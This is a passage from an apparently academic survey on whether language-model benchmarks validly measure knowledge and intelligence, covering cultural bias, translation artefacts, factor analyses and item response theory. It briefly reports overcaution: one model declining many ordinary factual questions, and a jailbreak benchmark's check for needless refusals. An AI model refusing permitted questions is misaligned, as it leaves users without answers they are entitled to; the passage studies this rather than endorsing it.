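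Even in the original comparison, the largest open models changed rank by an average of only 0.67 places on the sensitive questions, compared with 1.97 for mid-sized models. All 14 models are now far behind the leaders, and later studies using the split are small. *The Art of Asking* (2025) gives results for five models trained on differently prepared prompts, in English, German and Spanish. They scored 67.6% to 70.8% on agnostic questions and 60.5% to 67.0% on sensitive ones. Two pairs of adjacent models swapped ranks between the subsets, but the swaps mean little because one pair was a tenth of a point apart on the agnostic questions and the other was less than half a point apart on the sensitive ones.

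A test in which the culture varies gives better evidence that questions can favour particular models. For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 1,064 factual questions in 11 languages, using local sources. Each question has one short answer, and the researchers put every question to each of 21 models five times. The score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. Doubao is a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company where several of the researchers work.

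| Model | All languages | English | Chinese | Korean | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 74.9 | 56.8 | 73.9 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 44.5 | 62.4 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.8 | 62.1 | 43.9 | 56.4 | 35.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 58.4 | 11.3 | 62.8 | 42.0 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 44.3 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 34.0 | 27.6 |

Doubao beats GPT-5.5 by 11 points on the Chinese questions but trails it by 20 on the Japanese ones. Tests in Chinese alone and in Japanese alone would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which model knows more. General ability can't explain this reversal. Chen and colleagues attribute such profiles to differences in training data, which is plausible. Any home advantage is limited, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scores highest on the Chinese questions too. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge, but it only had to check whether a reply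 contained the reference answer, which leaves less room for favouritism than grading an essay would.

Claude Opus 4.7's low Chinese score in the table probably reflects a reluctance to answer more than ignorance, and it would be a mistake to read it as cultural bias. Although the score is far below that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, the model is very unlikely to have lost most of its predecessor's Chinese knowledge. Across all languages, Opus 4.7 declined to answer 38.8% of the questions, while Opus 4.6 declined 17.8%. When Opus 4.7 did answer, it was right 64.5% of the time, second only to Gemini.

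Chen and colleagues also compare their ranking with the one on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions in English. Among the models tested on both, GPT-5.2 rises from seventh to third on the locally written questions, while Qwen 3.5 Plus falls from second to eighth. They conclude that factual skill in one language can overstate or understate what a model knows about other cultures. Part of the shift may also come from how OpenAI built SimpleQA. It chose questions that its own earlier models tended to get wrong, so if GPT-5.2 has some of the same gaps, SimpleQA would rank it too low.

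### Colombian towns and English prompts

*Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) audits SimpleQA and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Zahra and colleagues examined all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and found that 117 ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. They traced these questions to a single contributor, as the makers of SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, had already done.

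A simple count by country would be misleading, because 128 of SimpleQA's 362 questions about the Global South are about Colombia. The 362 questions make up 8.4% of the total. Without the Colombian ones, 234 remain, or 5.4%. Anyone with a list of founding dates could answer nearly all of the Colombian questions, so they add almost nothing to the variety of knowledge tested. They also have little effect on the score. A model that answered every date question correctly would gain only 2.7 points over one that answered none, which could change the order of two models with close scores.

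For Chatbot Arena, Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from a public collection and found that 76.3% of the prompts were in English. They compared this with the estimated 25.9% of internet users who are English speakers. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. The collection dates from 2023, and they acknowledge that newer data would be better. The language of a prompt is also an imperfect guide to who wrote it, because many native speakers of Hindi or Dutch write to chatbots in English. The audit gives good reason to doubt that Arena voters represent the world's users. It doesn't show that other voters would rank the models differently, because Zahra and colleagues didn't compare rankings by language.

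Zahra and colleagues' more ambitious result comes from their own scoring guide. It gives each question 0 to 2 points on six dimensions, such as whether the answer can be found only in English archives and whether the question leaves out oral knowledge. Higher totals mean a less culturally responsive question. SimpleQA questions averaged 1.78 out of 12. The 50 questions the researchers wrote for comparison, about subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western science, averaged 0.64.

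Nearly all of the difference comes from the dimension about English archives, on which every SimpleQA question got 1 point and every comparison question got 0. Without it, the averages are 0.78 and 0.64. Giving every SimpleQA question that point is also questionable, since the sources for the Colombian questions include Spanish Wikipedia pages. A program using simple rules did the first round of scoring, and two people checked a sample of 52 questions. On two of the six dimensions, they agreed less often than chance would predict, even after discussing their differences. The scores therefore reflect the scoring guide more than SimpleQA, though the counts of questions and languages are reliable.

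### Translation and phrasing

Researchers usually translate an English test to find out whether a model works as well in other languages. A lower score on the translated test can mean that the model is worse in the other language, that the translation is bad, or that the scoring suits English better.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for differential item functioning in translated tests. They gave about 100 small open models the same questions in several languages and modelled the chance of a correct answer as

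P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Some languages are harder for models across the board, so the researchers used the quarter of items whose difficulty was most stable to put each language on the same scale as English. They then checked whether each remaining item was still easier or harder than its English version. (How well the order of difficulty survives translation is a separate matter, which concerns the structure of the scores.)

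On average, 31.8% of the Global MMLU items differed significantly from English, and the share in Swahili was 69%. On MGSM, a translated set of GSM8K problems, the average was 48.3%. When a model had an even chance of solving an item that differed significantly, that chance moved by about 38 percentage points.

If American content were the main cause, one would expect the opposite order, since arithmetic word problems contain much less of it than MMLU does. Faulty or awkward translation is a likelier explanation for many of the MGSM shifts. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found several translation errors in MGSM and inconsistent methods of extracting the final answer from a model's reply. Fixing both problems eliminated most of the gap between languages. The exact shares from Dhar and colleagues also call for some caution. All their models have fewer than 20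 billion parameters, and many open models are variants of the same few originals, so 100 of them provide less independent evidence than 100 people would.

Translation faults matter for stronger systems too. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) gives AI agents the same tasks in English and in other languages. Translation defects affect at most 6.4% of the dataset, but they accounted for 59% of the tasks that an agent passed in English and never passed in the other language. A small number of bad translations can thus produce most of what look like the model's clearest failures.

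Bad translations don't always lower scores. Singh and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the sensitive MMLU questions. In French, models generally did better on the human version. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did considerably better on the machine version, probably because much of the Yoruba text they had trained on was machine-translated. The higher score would therefore overstate how well these models work for Yoruba speakers.

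Even a correct translation may use words to which a model assigns low probability, which can lower its score under likelihood scoring. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured how much of the score gap between languages comes from such wording. They trained English models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, then trained Spanish models of the same sizes on a translation of the English models' training text. Both sets of models were trained on the same facts, so a fair test should give them about the same score.

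Under ordinary likelihood scoring, the English models led by up to 3.8 points on multiple-choice tests. Janeiro and colleagues then applied a method they call ParaEval. Another AI model writes several paraphrases of every answer option, right and wrong, and each option gets the score of its most probable phrasing:

score of option i = max over j of log P(phrasing j of option i | question)

The option with the highest score is the model's answer. With this method, the largest gap, on MMLU, shrank from 3.8 points to 0.5, and no multiple-choice gap was much above half a point. In a second experiment, Janeiro and colleagues removed the language difference by training two English models, one on ordinary text and the other on text translated into Spanish and back. The first model led by 4.4 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible ending, but trailed by 1.3 points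 with ParaEval.

Paraphrasing didn't remove every gap. On TriviaQA, where models write their own answers, adding alternative correct answers only reduced the 3-billion-parameter English model's lead from 8.9 points to 6.6. When three AI judges graded the answers instead, all the TriviaQA gaps fell below two points. Much of the remaining gap therefore also seems to come from scoring.

These results are strong evidence that a gap of three or four points under likelihood scoring may not reflect any difference in knowledge. They don't show that models trained on ordinary Spanish text would know as much about MMLU's subjects, because the Spanish models in the experiment were trained on translated English web pages, including any content about American law and history. Pages originally written in Spanish cover different things, and the experiment deliberately removed that difference.

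### Do scores carry over to users elsewhere?

A translated American exam can't test whether a model knows Moroccan habits, which it needs to know to help someone in Morocco with everyday life. The BLEnD benchmark was built to test this kind of knowledge, with questions such as when people usually have dinner or what schoolchildren most often eat as a snack. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 33 pairs of language and region. At least five local people answered each set of questions without using search engines or AI.

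On the new questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 92.7% when choosing from four options and 59.5% when writing a short answer. The short-answer scores ranged from 85% for Singapore in English to 31% for Morocco in Arabic. Ousidhoum and colleagues also asked many of the questions in English, which helps to separate knowledge of a place from skill in its language. GPT-4.1 answered 60% of the questions about Ireland correctly in English and 41% in Irish, so the Irish-language score understates its knowledge of Ireland. For France, it scored higher in French (79%) than in English (67%).

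The 59.5% probably understates what the model knows. The scoring program counts an answer only if it matches one that the local people gave, apart from small differences in form. When one team had people check its system's Persian answers, their score was 18 points higher than the program's. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, but the winning team, which gave GPT-5.2 a library of documents about each region, averaged 59.5% too. This suggests that either newer models don't know much more or the scorer can't detect the difference. Scores on older BLEnD questions probably overstate what models know. Some systems got perfect scores, and Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that recent models had trained on the questions, which have been public since 2024.

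*Global PIQA* (2025) also found that the best models did well overall but worse in languages with less text online. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote this test of practical common sense in over 100 languages, and more than half of the examples in its main part refer to local foods, customs or other cultural details. Scores can improve quickly. On *PUMA* (2026), a test of Polish culture that uses images and documents, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.7 and Claude Fable 5 scored 78.0.

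Han and colleagues removed the questions that GPT-4o had flagged as culturally unsuitable. GPT-4o still scored lower in other languages than in English, by about 2 points on MMLU and 11 on HellaSwag, which suggests that culture is not the only cause of the gap. Translation may account for some of the remaining difference, as with MGSM.

An English score may not hold elsewhere, and the size of the error depends on the use. For school arithmetic in a widely spoken language, most of the apparent loss may come from the test. For local customs or a language like Irish, the loss is large enough that a buyer should look for a local test before relying on the model. When Chen and colleagues gave models web search, the gains on their questions were small and uneven. Even on local tests, comparing one country's score with another's is unwise because the questions can differ in difficulty. Chen and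 colleagues' Thai questions, for instance, are easier than their Japanese ones.

### One culture's knowledge as intelligence

Defenders of MMLU can reply that any test of knowledge has to cover particular subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues built it to measure what models learn in training, and American history is a proper part of that. A model that doesn't know American history lacks some of this knowledge and should lose points. On this view, the cultural content only needs an accurate label, such as "academic and professional knowledge, with an American emphasis".

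The reply works for the claim that a model is knowledgeable, but not for the claim that it is intelligent. Intelligence tests for people do include vocabulary and general knowledge, and Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory counts acquired knowledge as a broad ability. Among people who grew up in the same country and went to similar schools, those who know more words have usually learned more from the same opportunities. Inferring ability to learn from knowledge is unreliable for a recent immigrant, which is why Raven's test was useful. It is also unreliable for language models, because each company chooses its own training text. If one model knows more American law than another, it may have learned better or it may just have read more American law.

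Culturally sensitive questions distort MMLU scores only modestly. If a model scores ten points higher on these questions than an equally able rival, purely because of its training text, its total is 2.8 points too high, since they make up 28% of the test. That matters when comparing closely matched models, but it is too small to make a weak model look strong. Tests of coding or mathematics should have much less of this problem, judging by MMLU's science subjects, where 3% of questions are culturally sensitive.

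Zahra and colleagues object that SimpleQA accepts only questions with a single indisputable answer, a limit that no correction of scores would fix. The benchmark can include a question about when a Colombian town became a municipality, but not one about contested or orally transmitted accounts of who lived there before. Zahra and colleagues are right that this is a choice about what counts as knowledge, but the choice is reasonable for a test of short, checkable facts, which is how OpenAI presents SimpleQA. It becomes a fault when someone cites the score as evidence of how much a model knows about the world or how intelligent it is.

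Deleting the culturally sensitive questions would remove two thirds of MMLU's humanities questions and raise the share of science and mathematics in the sample from 33% to 45%. This would reduce construct-irrelevant variance but increase construct underrepresentation, since a general measure of ability that hardly covers history, law or morals leaves out much of what educated people think about. Adding the history and law of other countries would avoid this problem, but would require many more questions and native speakers to write them.

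## Statistical analyses of whether scores share a general factor

Removing law and history from a test matters less if the models that are good at law are also good at physics, because the ranking would stay much the same whichever subjects the examiner kept. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people for more than a century, and many regard it as the main evidence for general intelligence.

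Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as classics and music. He proposed that people differ in a single quantity, g, that helps with every mental task. Later researchers found the same pattern with other tests and in many cultures. Psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold when every test in a set correlates positively with every other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that two mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and cites evidence of a general factor in dogs and orangutans.

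### How to extract a general factor

A researcher first rescales each test so that its scores have a variance of 1. With k tests, the total variance is then k. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from one test-taker to another, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. If all the tests correlate equally, at r, the best weights are equal too, at 1/√k each, and the variance of the sum is

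(1/k) × (k + k(k − 1)r) = 1 + (k − 1)r

because each test contributes its own variance of 1, and each test paired with each of the others contributes r. Dividing by the total variance gives the share that the component explains:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Krakauer examined eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Their scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval correlated at 0.90 on average, and the first component explained 92% of the variance. When four tests all correlate at 0.90, the first component must explain 3.7/4 of the variance, or about 92%. The 92% therefore restates the correlations and adds no information about what causes them.

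The share of variance explained by the first principal component also depends on the number of tests. If tests correlate at 0.47, a typical value for people, the share is 60% with four tests and 51% with twelve. Even four unrelated tests give 25%. Factor analysis avoids this problem by separating what the tests have in common from what is specific to each, including random error. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, a single general factor accounts for a share r of the variance however many tests there are, so 47% for people and 90% for Krakauer's eight models. Researchers often compare percentages from the two methods, although they aren't directly comparable.

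### What the studies of models found

Ryan Burnell and colleagues made the first attempt in 2023, with 29 models. According to Kearns, they found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two, at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The statistical fit was well below the usual standard, as Burnell and colleagues expected with such a small sample.

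Ilić and Gignac had far more data, from 591 open models on a public leaderboard. They arranged the scores into 12 tests, nine of them built from MMLU questions. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, much higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four group factors from CHC theory (reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics), but fitting that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. A simpler structure fitted acceptably, with a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, against 40 to 50% in people, and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

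Some of those correlations would be very odd in people. Scores on a test of medical genetics, clinical knowledge, human ageing and sexuality correlated at 0.98 with scores on a test of international law, business ethics and philosophy. Doctors and lawyers know different things because nobody has time to study everything. The models had trained on broad collections of text, so they seem to have differed mainly in how much they knew overall, not in which subjects they knew.

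Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or achievement, meaning what models have learned. Krakauer writes that they settled on achievement, but they only give reasons to lean towards it. Intelligence tests need unfamiliar problems, and a model may have trained on something close to the test. Also, none of their 12 tests measured reasoning about new problems well. Two of the three they assigned to reasoning were school mathematics, and the other was HellaSwag, in which a model might have to choose what a woman with a bucket does next when her dog is avoiding a bath.

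Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) report the most recent large analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. In the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, they found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance and that every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. They conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

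### Did the factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

Krakauer thinks the general factor rose and then fell. He divided models by release date and calculated the first component for each period, using the same four tests.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
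| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers all took the same approach until early 2024, making models bigger and training them on more text, and then began to specialise, with models such as o1 that reason at length before answering. This is plausible, but the 64% figure comes from four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real relationship, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle out of twenty, and with four models this would happen more often. The low figure is therefore compatible with a weak factor, a strong one or none. Leading models were also close to full marks on some of these tests by then, and small differences near the top of a scale correlate poorly even if the underlying abilities are correlated.

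Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few. He relies more on a version with a fifth test, GPQA Diamond, in which the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods. But each period has only seven models. The 77% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.71, and with seven models, a single correlation of that size is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.95.

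Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores of 19 models and finds that seven of the ten correlations then left among the five tests are negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten. He reads this as hidden specialisation, with skill at one kind of task coming at the expense of another. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations by itself. The five tests have nearly equal weights, so removing the component is much like subtracting each model's average, and a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. For five tests with equal spread, the remaining correlations must average −1/4 even without a trade-off. The positive correlations are more informative. MATH and GPQA still correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests that hard problems and routine ones differ somewhat in what they require.

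### A dominant factor without a general ability

A general factor can appear in scores for unrelated abilities if the scores all rise over time. In a hypothetical case, companies have a separate team for each of four benchmarks, and each team buys its own training data and raises its benchmark score by ten points a year. Around that trend, scores vary randomly and independently on each benchmark, with a standard deviation of five points. A researcher collects equal numbers of models from each of five successive years. The trend contributes a variance of 200 to each benchmark (100 times the variance of the years, which is 2), and chance contributes 25. Any two benchmarks therefore correlate at 200/225, or 0.89, and the first principal component explains 92% of the variance.

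This is the share that Krakauer found at the peak, and it comes entirely from comparing models from different years. If the researcher compared only models from the same year, the correlations would be zero and the component would explain 25% of the variance. Model size could have the same effect if bigger models did better on each benchmark for separate reasons.

Krakauer tested how much release dates contribute to the real factor by subtracting the average trend over time from each test's scores. The first component's share of the variance across five tests fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time strengthens the factor but doesn't produce all of it. Five tests with Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 would give 78%, so the two studies agree closely when the same method is used. Subtracting the trend doesn't remove differences in model size, because companies release large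 and small models at the same time.

Psychologists have also proposed ways for a general factor to arise in people without any general capacity. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small, unrelated elements of the mind, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. If there are 1,000 such elements and each test uses a random 900, two tests will share about 810, which gives a correlation of 810/900, or 0.90. With four such tests, the first factor would again explain about 92% of the variance, even though no element is general. Thomson's theory fits language models fairly well, because to answer almost any benchmark question, a model has to parse English, keep track of what refers to what, follow instructions and produce an answer in the right format.

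According to another theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more from a maths book. Training could work in a similar way if what a model learns from computer code improves its logic. All these accounts predict positive correlations, so a table of scores isn't enough to choose between them. Experiments that change one part of the training and measure the effect on the model's other abilities would be more informative.

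### How much of the factor is size?

Kearns argues that the general factor in these studies mostly reflects model size. The analysis used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes spotting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variance, and model size explained about 47% of the variation between models on that factor.

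Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which the logarithm of an AI model's number of parameters affects each capability. The capabilities determine the score on each task along an S-shaped curve, since scores can't fall much below guessing or rise above 100%. Each task also has its own error term, which allows for peculiarities such as confusing instructions. The structured model produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. One was strongest on simple counting and parsing, another on sarcasm and common sense, and the last on following a situation through many steps.

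But the change came from the S-shaped curve. When Kearns used the curve and left size out, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. All three factors in the full model also rise with size, so they are probably correlated, and a psychologist could extract a general factor from them in a second step.

Other results in the thesis also suggest that size explains only part of the pattern. Adjusting each task for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the usual value for people. Kearns also tested how well capabilities predict performance on an unseen task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the capabilities from the other 18, used the weaker 80% of models to fit how those capabilities related to the hidden task, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 for predictions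 from size alone, 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 1.16 for the structured model. Capabilities that reflected only size would be unlikely to predict scores so much better than size did.

The structured model's advantage over principal components is much less certain. The structured model was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the total gain came from a single task about the order of events.

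If larger networks become better at everything because they can learn more complicated patterns, then size is one cause of general ability, not a competing explanation, and adjusting for size removes part of what is being studied. Ilić and Gignac take roughly this view. They compare the number of parameters to the density of neurons in a brain, and find that parameter count explains about a quarter of the variation in their general factor. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale because it doesn't include the amount of training text, so adjusting for it alone can remove too much or too little.

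### Thousands of models, few independent ones

A sample of 4,395 would be large in psychology, but factor analysis assumes that the test-takers are separate individuals. The leaderboard that Kearns used covers 4,576 models with only 64 architectures, and many of the models are modified versions of the same few originals. A psychologist who tested 1,000 clones of ten people, each with slightly different schooling, would learn little more about human differences than from testing the original ten.

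Ilić and Gignac tried to remove near-copies, cutting 3,862 models to 591. In the last cut, they treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and names within 20 single-character edits of each other. A copy with a very different name would have passed. They got similar results from larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, but those contain the same model families, so the agreement doesn't settle whether related models affected the results.

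The models are even less independent because their training text overlaps and their developers focus on the same known benchmarks, which also weakened Freiesleben's proposal. Leaks could add to the correlations too, because a developer who fails to filter one benchmark out of the training data has probably failed to filter out others, and the resulting model will get inflated scores on all of them.

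The format of the tests is another possible cause of a general factor, since practice with multiple-choice questions raised MMLU scores in the experiments on training for the test task. All 19 of Kearns's tasks are multiple choice, as are 11 of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests. The exception, GSM8K, correlated with the other 11 at 0.68 on average, not far below the overall average of 0.73, so a shared format explains little of Ilić and Gignac's factor.

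Some features of the sample can instead lower the correlations between scores. As Kearns points out, companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. If a company will release a model that is excellent at either code or writing, released models that are weak at code will tend to be good at writing, which lowers the correlation between the two. The strength of the factor among all the models that companies could build is therefore hard to estimate, and it isn't obvious that researchers should want to know it.

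### From a factor to intelligence

A factor describes differences between models, so it doesn't indicate how able any of them is. If every model answered every question correctly, there would be no differences and no factor. If every model did poorly, but the worst at maths were also the worst at history, the factor could be very strong. By Krakauer's figures, the factor was strongest among models from 2023 and early 2024, which could do much less than later models. Psychologists use "general intelligence" for the correlation between abilities, while people in AI mostly use it for a high level of many abilities, so evidence for the first isn't evidence for the second.

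Ilić and Gignac calculated that the general factor accounts for about 94% of the variance in a total score over their 12 tests, so an average of such tests ranks models dependably on whatever the tests have in common. But the high correlations among the tests weaken claims about specific abilities. If a law score and a health score correlate at 0.98, the law score is hardly evidence of legal knowledge in particular, and there is little discriminant evidence for either test.

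Borsboom requires that a real attribute cause the scores. The factor still does not establish this, because Thomson's overlapping samples and the separate teams in the example above can produce the same 92% as a general capacity.

### The same pattern in people and models

Several of these researchers compare the factor in models with the one in people. For such a comparison to say anything about intelligence, the tests have to measure the same thing in both groups. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and check it with an equation for each test:

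score = τ + λθ + error

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, λ is how strongly the score depends on that ability, and τ is the expected score when θ is zero. The test is invariant if τ and λ are the same for people and models, so that a person and a model with equal ability get the same score on average. If τ differs, the test is easier for one group for reasons other than ability. If λ differs, an extra point corresponds to a larger difference in ability in one group than in the other.

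Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten AI models, and their results cast doubt on whether invariance holds. People solved 81% of Raven-style matrices presented as pictures but only about 43% of a version made of letters and symbols, whereas the models tended to do better on the symbols. In another test, players search boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes they have already ruled out. People mainly struggled to remember their earlier moves, and they scored 0.98 out of 1 when given a full record of them. The models always had the full record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version because they couldn't work out the next move from it. A middling score on this test would therefore indicate poor memory in a person but not in a model.

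The models' scores on the picture matrices were also almost unrelated to their average on other benchmarks (r = 0.09), although tests of this kind are among the best indicators of g in people. This comparison includes at most ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The human samples were small too, with nine people taking the symbolic matrices and 11 the box search. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer current.

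Even perfect invariance would not show that scores have the same cause in people and in models. Bigger dogs have longer legs, heavier skulls and wider paws, so one factor accounts for most differences in their measurements. One factor also dominates among towns, because bigger towns have more dentists, cinemas and bus stops. The two tables of correlations could match to the second decimal place, even though growth causes one pattern and population causes the other. Differences between people on mental tests come from genes, schooling and health, among other things, while differences between models come from size, training data and the choices of a few companies.

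### Looking at single questions

Factor analysis starts from total scores, which can hide large differences between the questions in a test. Item response theory models the answer to each question. Its simplest version, familiar from the study of translated questions, has only the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty b. A fuller version adds two quantities:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

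Here c is the chance that a very weak model gets the question right, and a, the discrimination, is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A program estimates all these values together by finding the ones that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

If a question has four options, c is 0.25. With a discrimination of 2, a model whose ability is one unit below the question's difficulty has a 34% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit above has a 91% chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 53% and 72%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of which model is better. Test designers usually prefer questions with high discrimination, though Parupudi's results suggest that some questions separate models only because the models' answers change with the format.

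The ability θ has the same weakness as the general factor. θ stands for whatever makes a model more likely to answer this set of questions correctly, and the mathematics doesn't show what that is. The formula also assumes that it is a single ability.

*BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in September 2026, lets each question depend on several abilities and estimates separately how well the question distinguishes stronger from weaker models on each one. Ai2 applied it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. Ai2 found two dimensions, which it identifies as safety and general reasoning, and found the same two when it repeated the analysis from scratch.

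BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather try to book an Uber, and the model has to answer from the evidence given rather than from assumptions about age. Developers commonly count BBQ as a safety test, but its scores were much more closely related to general reasoning than to safety. A low score may therefore partly reflect a model losing track of who did what, which would be construct-irrelevant difficulty in a test of prejudice. Alternatively, newer models tend to reason better, and their developers may also have trained them harder against stereotypes, which would link BBQ scores to reasoning even if the questions required little of it.

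Models that reasoned better scored worse on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge about subjects such as biological weapons. This is because Ai2's version gives a model points for refusing or failing to supply the knowledge, so weak models can look safe because they lack it. Other benchmarks measured more than one trait. In WildJailbreak, for example, scores on harmful requests mostly measured safety, while scores on harmless requests, which check for needless refusals, were more closely related to reasoning.

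BenchMIRT's two dimensions are compatible with the single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found, because the two teams analysed different kinds of test. Ten of the 16 benchmarks Ai2 analysed came from a safety collection, while the ten benchmarks in the other study measured capability. A researcher who added ten tests of spatial skill might well find a spatial dimension. The number of dimensions therefore depends on which tests the researcher includes, and a single factor among capability benchmarks may only mean that nobody included a test of anything else.

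Researchers can also use item response theory to check invariance within a group of models by giving them the same questions in different languages. Dhar and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty, discrimination and guessing separately for each language, then checked whether the questions kept their order. The rank correlation between two languages averaged about 0.5 for difficulty and 0.35 for guessing, but only about 0.1 for discrimination, so a question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may do so poorly in Japanese.

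Noisy estimates could explain such a low figure, since discrimination is hard to estimate from about 100 models. Dhar and colleagues tested this by splitting the models into halves and repeating the estimates within each language. The halves agreed well, which is some evidence against noise, but models derived from the same original probably ended up in both halves and inflated the agreement. If discrimination does change this much between languages, a translated test may measure a somewhat different mixture of abilities, even when the average score stays the same.

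This affects evaluators who save money by running only the most informative questions. Dhar and colleagues chose half the questions in one language and compared how models ranked on them with how they ranked on the full test in another language. For Global MMLU, the rank correlation was 0.88 when they chose by difficulty alone and 0.73 when they also used discrimination and guessing. For the arithmetic problems in MGSM, it was about 0.95 either way. On both tests, choosing questions by how many models got them right worked as well as choosing by estimated difficulty.

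## Comparisons of scores with performance outside the test

Kearns's model of capabilities could predict how an AI model would do on a set of benchmark questions it had not yet taken, but people who look up a score usually want to predict performance on work that nobody has turned into a test. Predictive validity is the degree to which scores predict a later outcome, such as a student's grades or a supervisor's rating. Even for people, test scores predict such outcomes only modestly. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation between tests of general mental ability and job performance at 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022).

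Comparisons with performance outside the test are the strongest evidence for a broad claim about ability. Two benchmarks can agree because they share faults, but a benchmark shares far fewer faults with a software project's record of accepted work. Checking whether scores forecast outside performance also directly tests the extrapolation step in Kane's argument, without first having to define intelligence. Forecasting a single outcome supports only a narrow interpretation, though. If a coding score forecasts success at coding jobs, the benchmark is a good coding test. To support a claim of general intelligence, a score would have to forecast success at many kinds of work, including kinds the benchmark's designers did not have in mind.

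Such evidence is scarce. Collecting outcomes can take months or years, and companies replace their models faster than that. Most records of how well models do at work belong to the companies that make or use them, and the outcome depends partly on the person using the model. The few models that people trust with serious work also tend to have similar scores, which can hide a relationship that exists. If a score correlates with an outcome at r across all models, and the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation within a selected group is

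r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where u is the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread among all models. A correlation of 0.8 across all models shrinks to 0.37 among leading models whose scores vary only 30% as much. A study of eight such models would probably fail to detect it.

### Problems with no answer to leak

The clearest evidence that models have real ability comes from open problems in mathematics. Nobody knew the answers, so the training data couldn't contain them, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable form. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The increase came from AI systems, working alone or with mathematicians. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared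 with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the systems weren't merely good at finding counterexamples.

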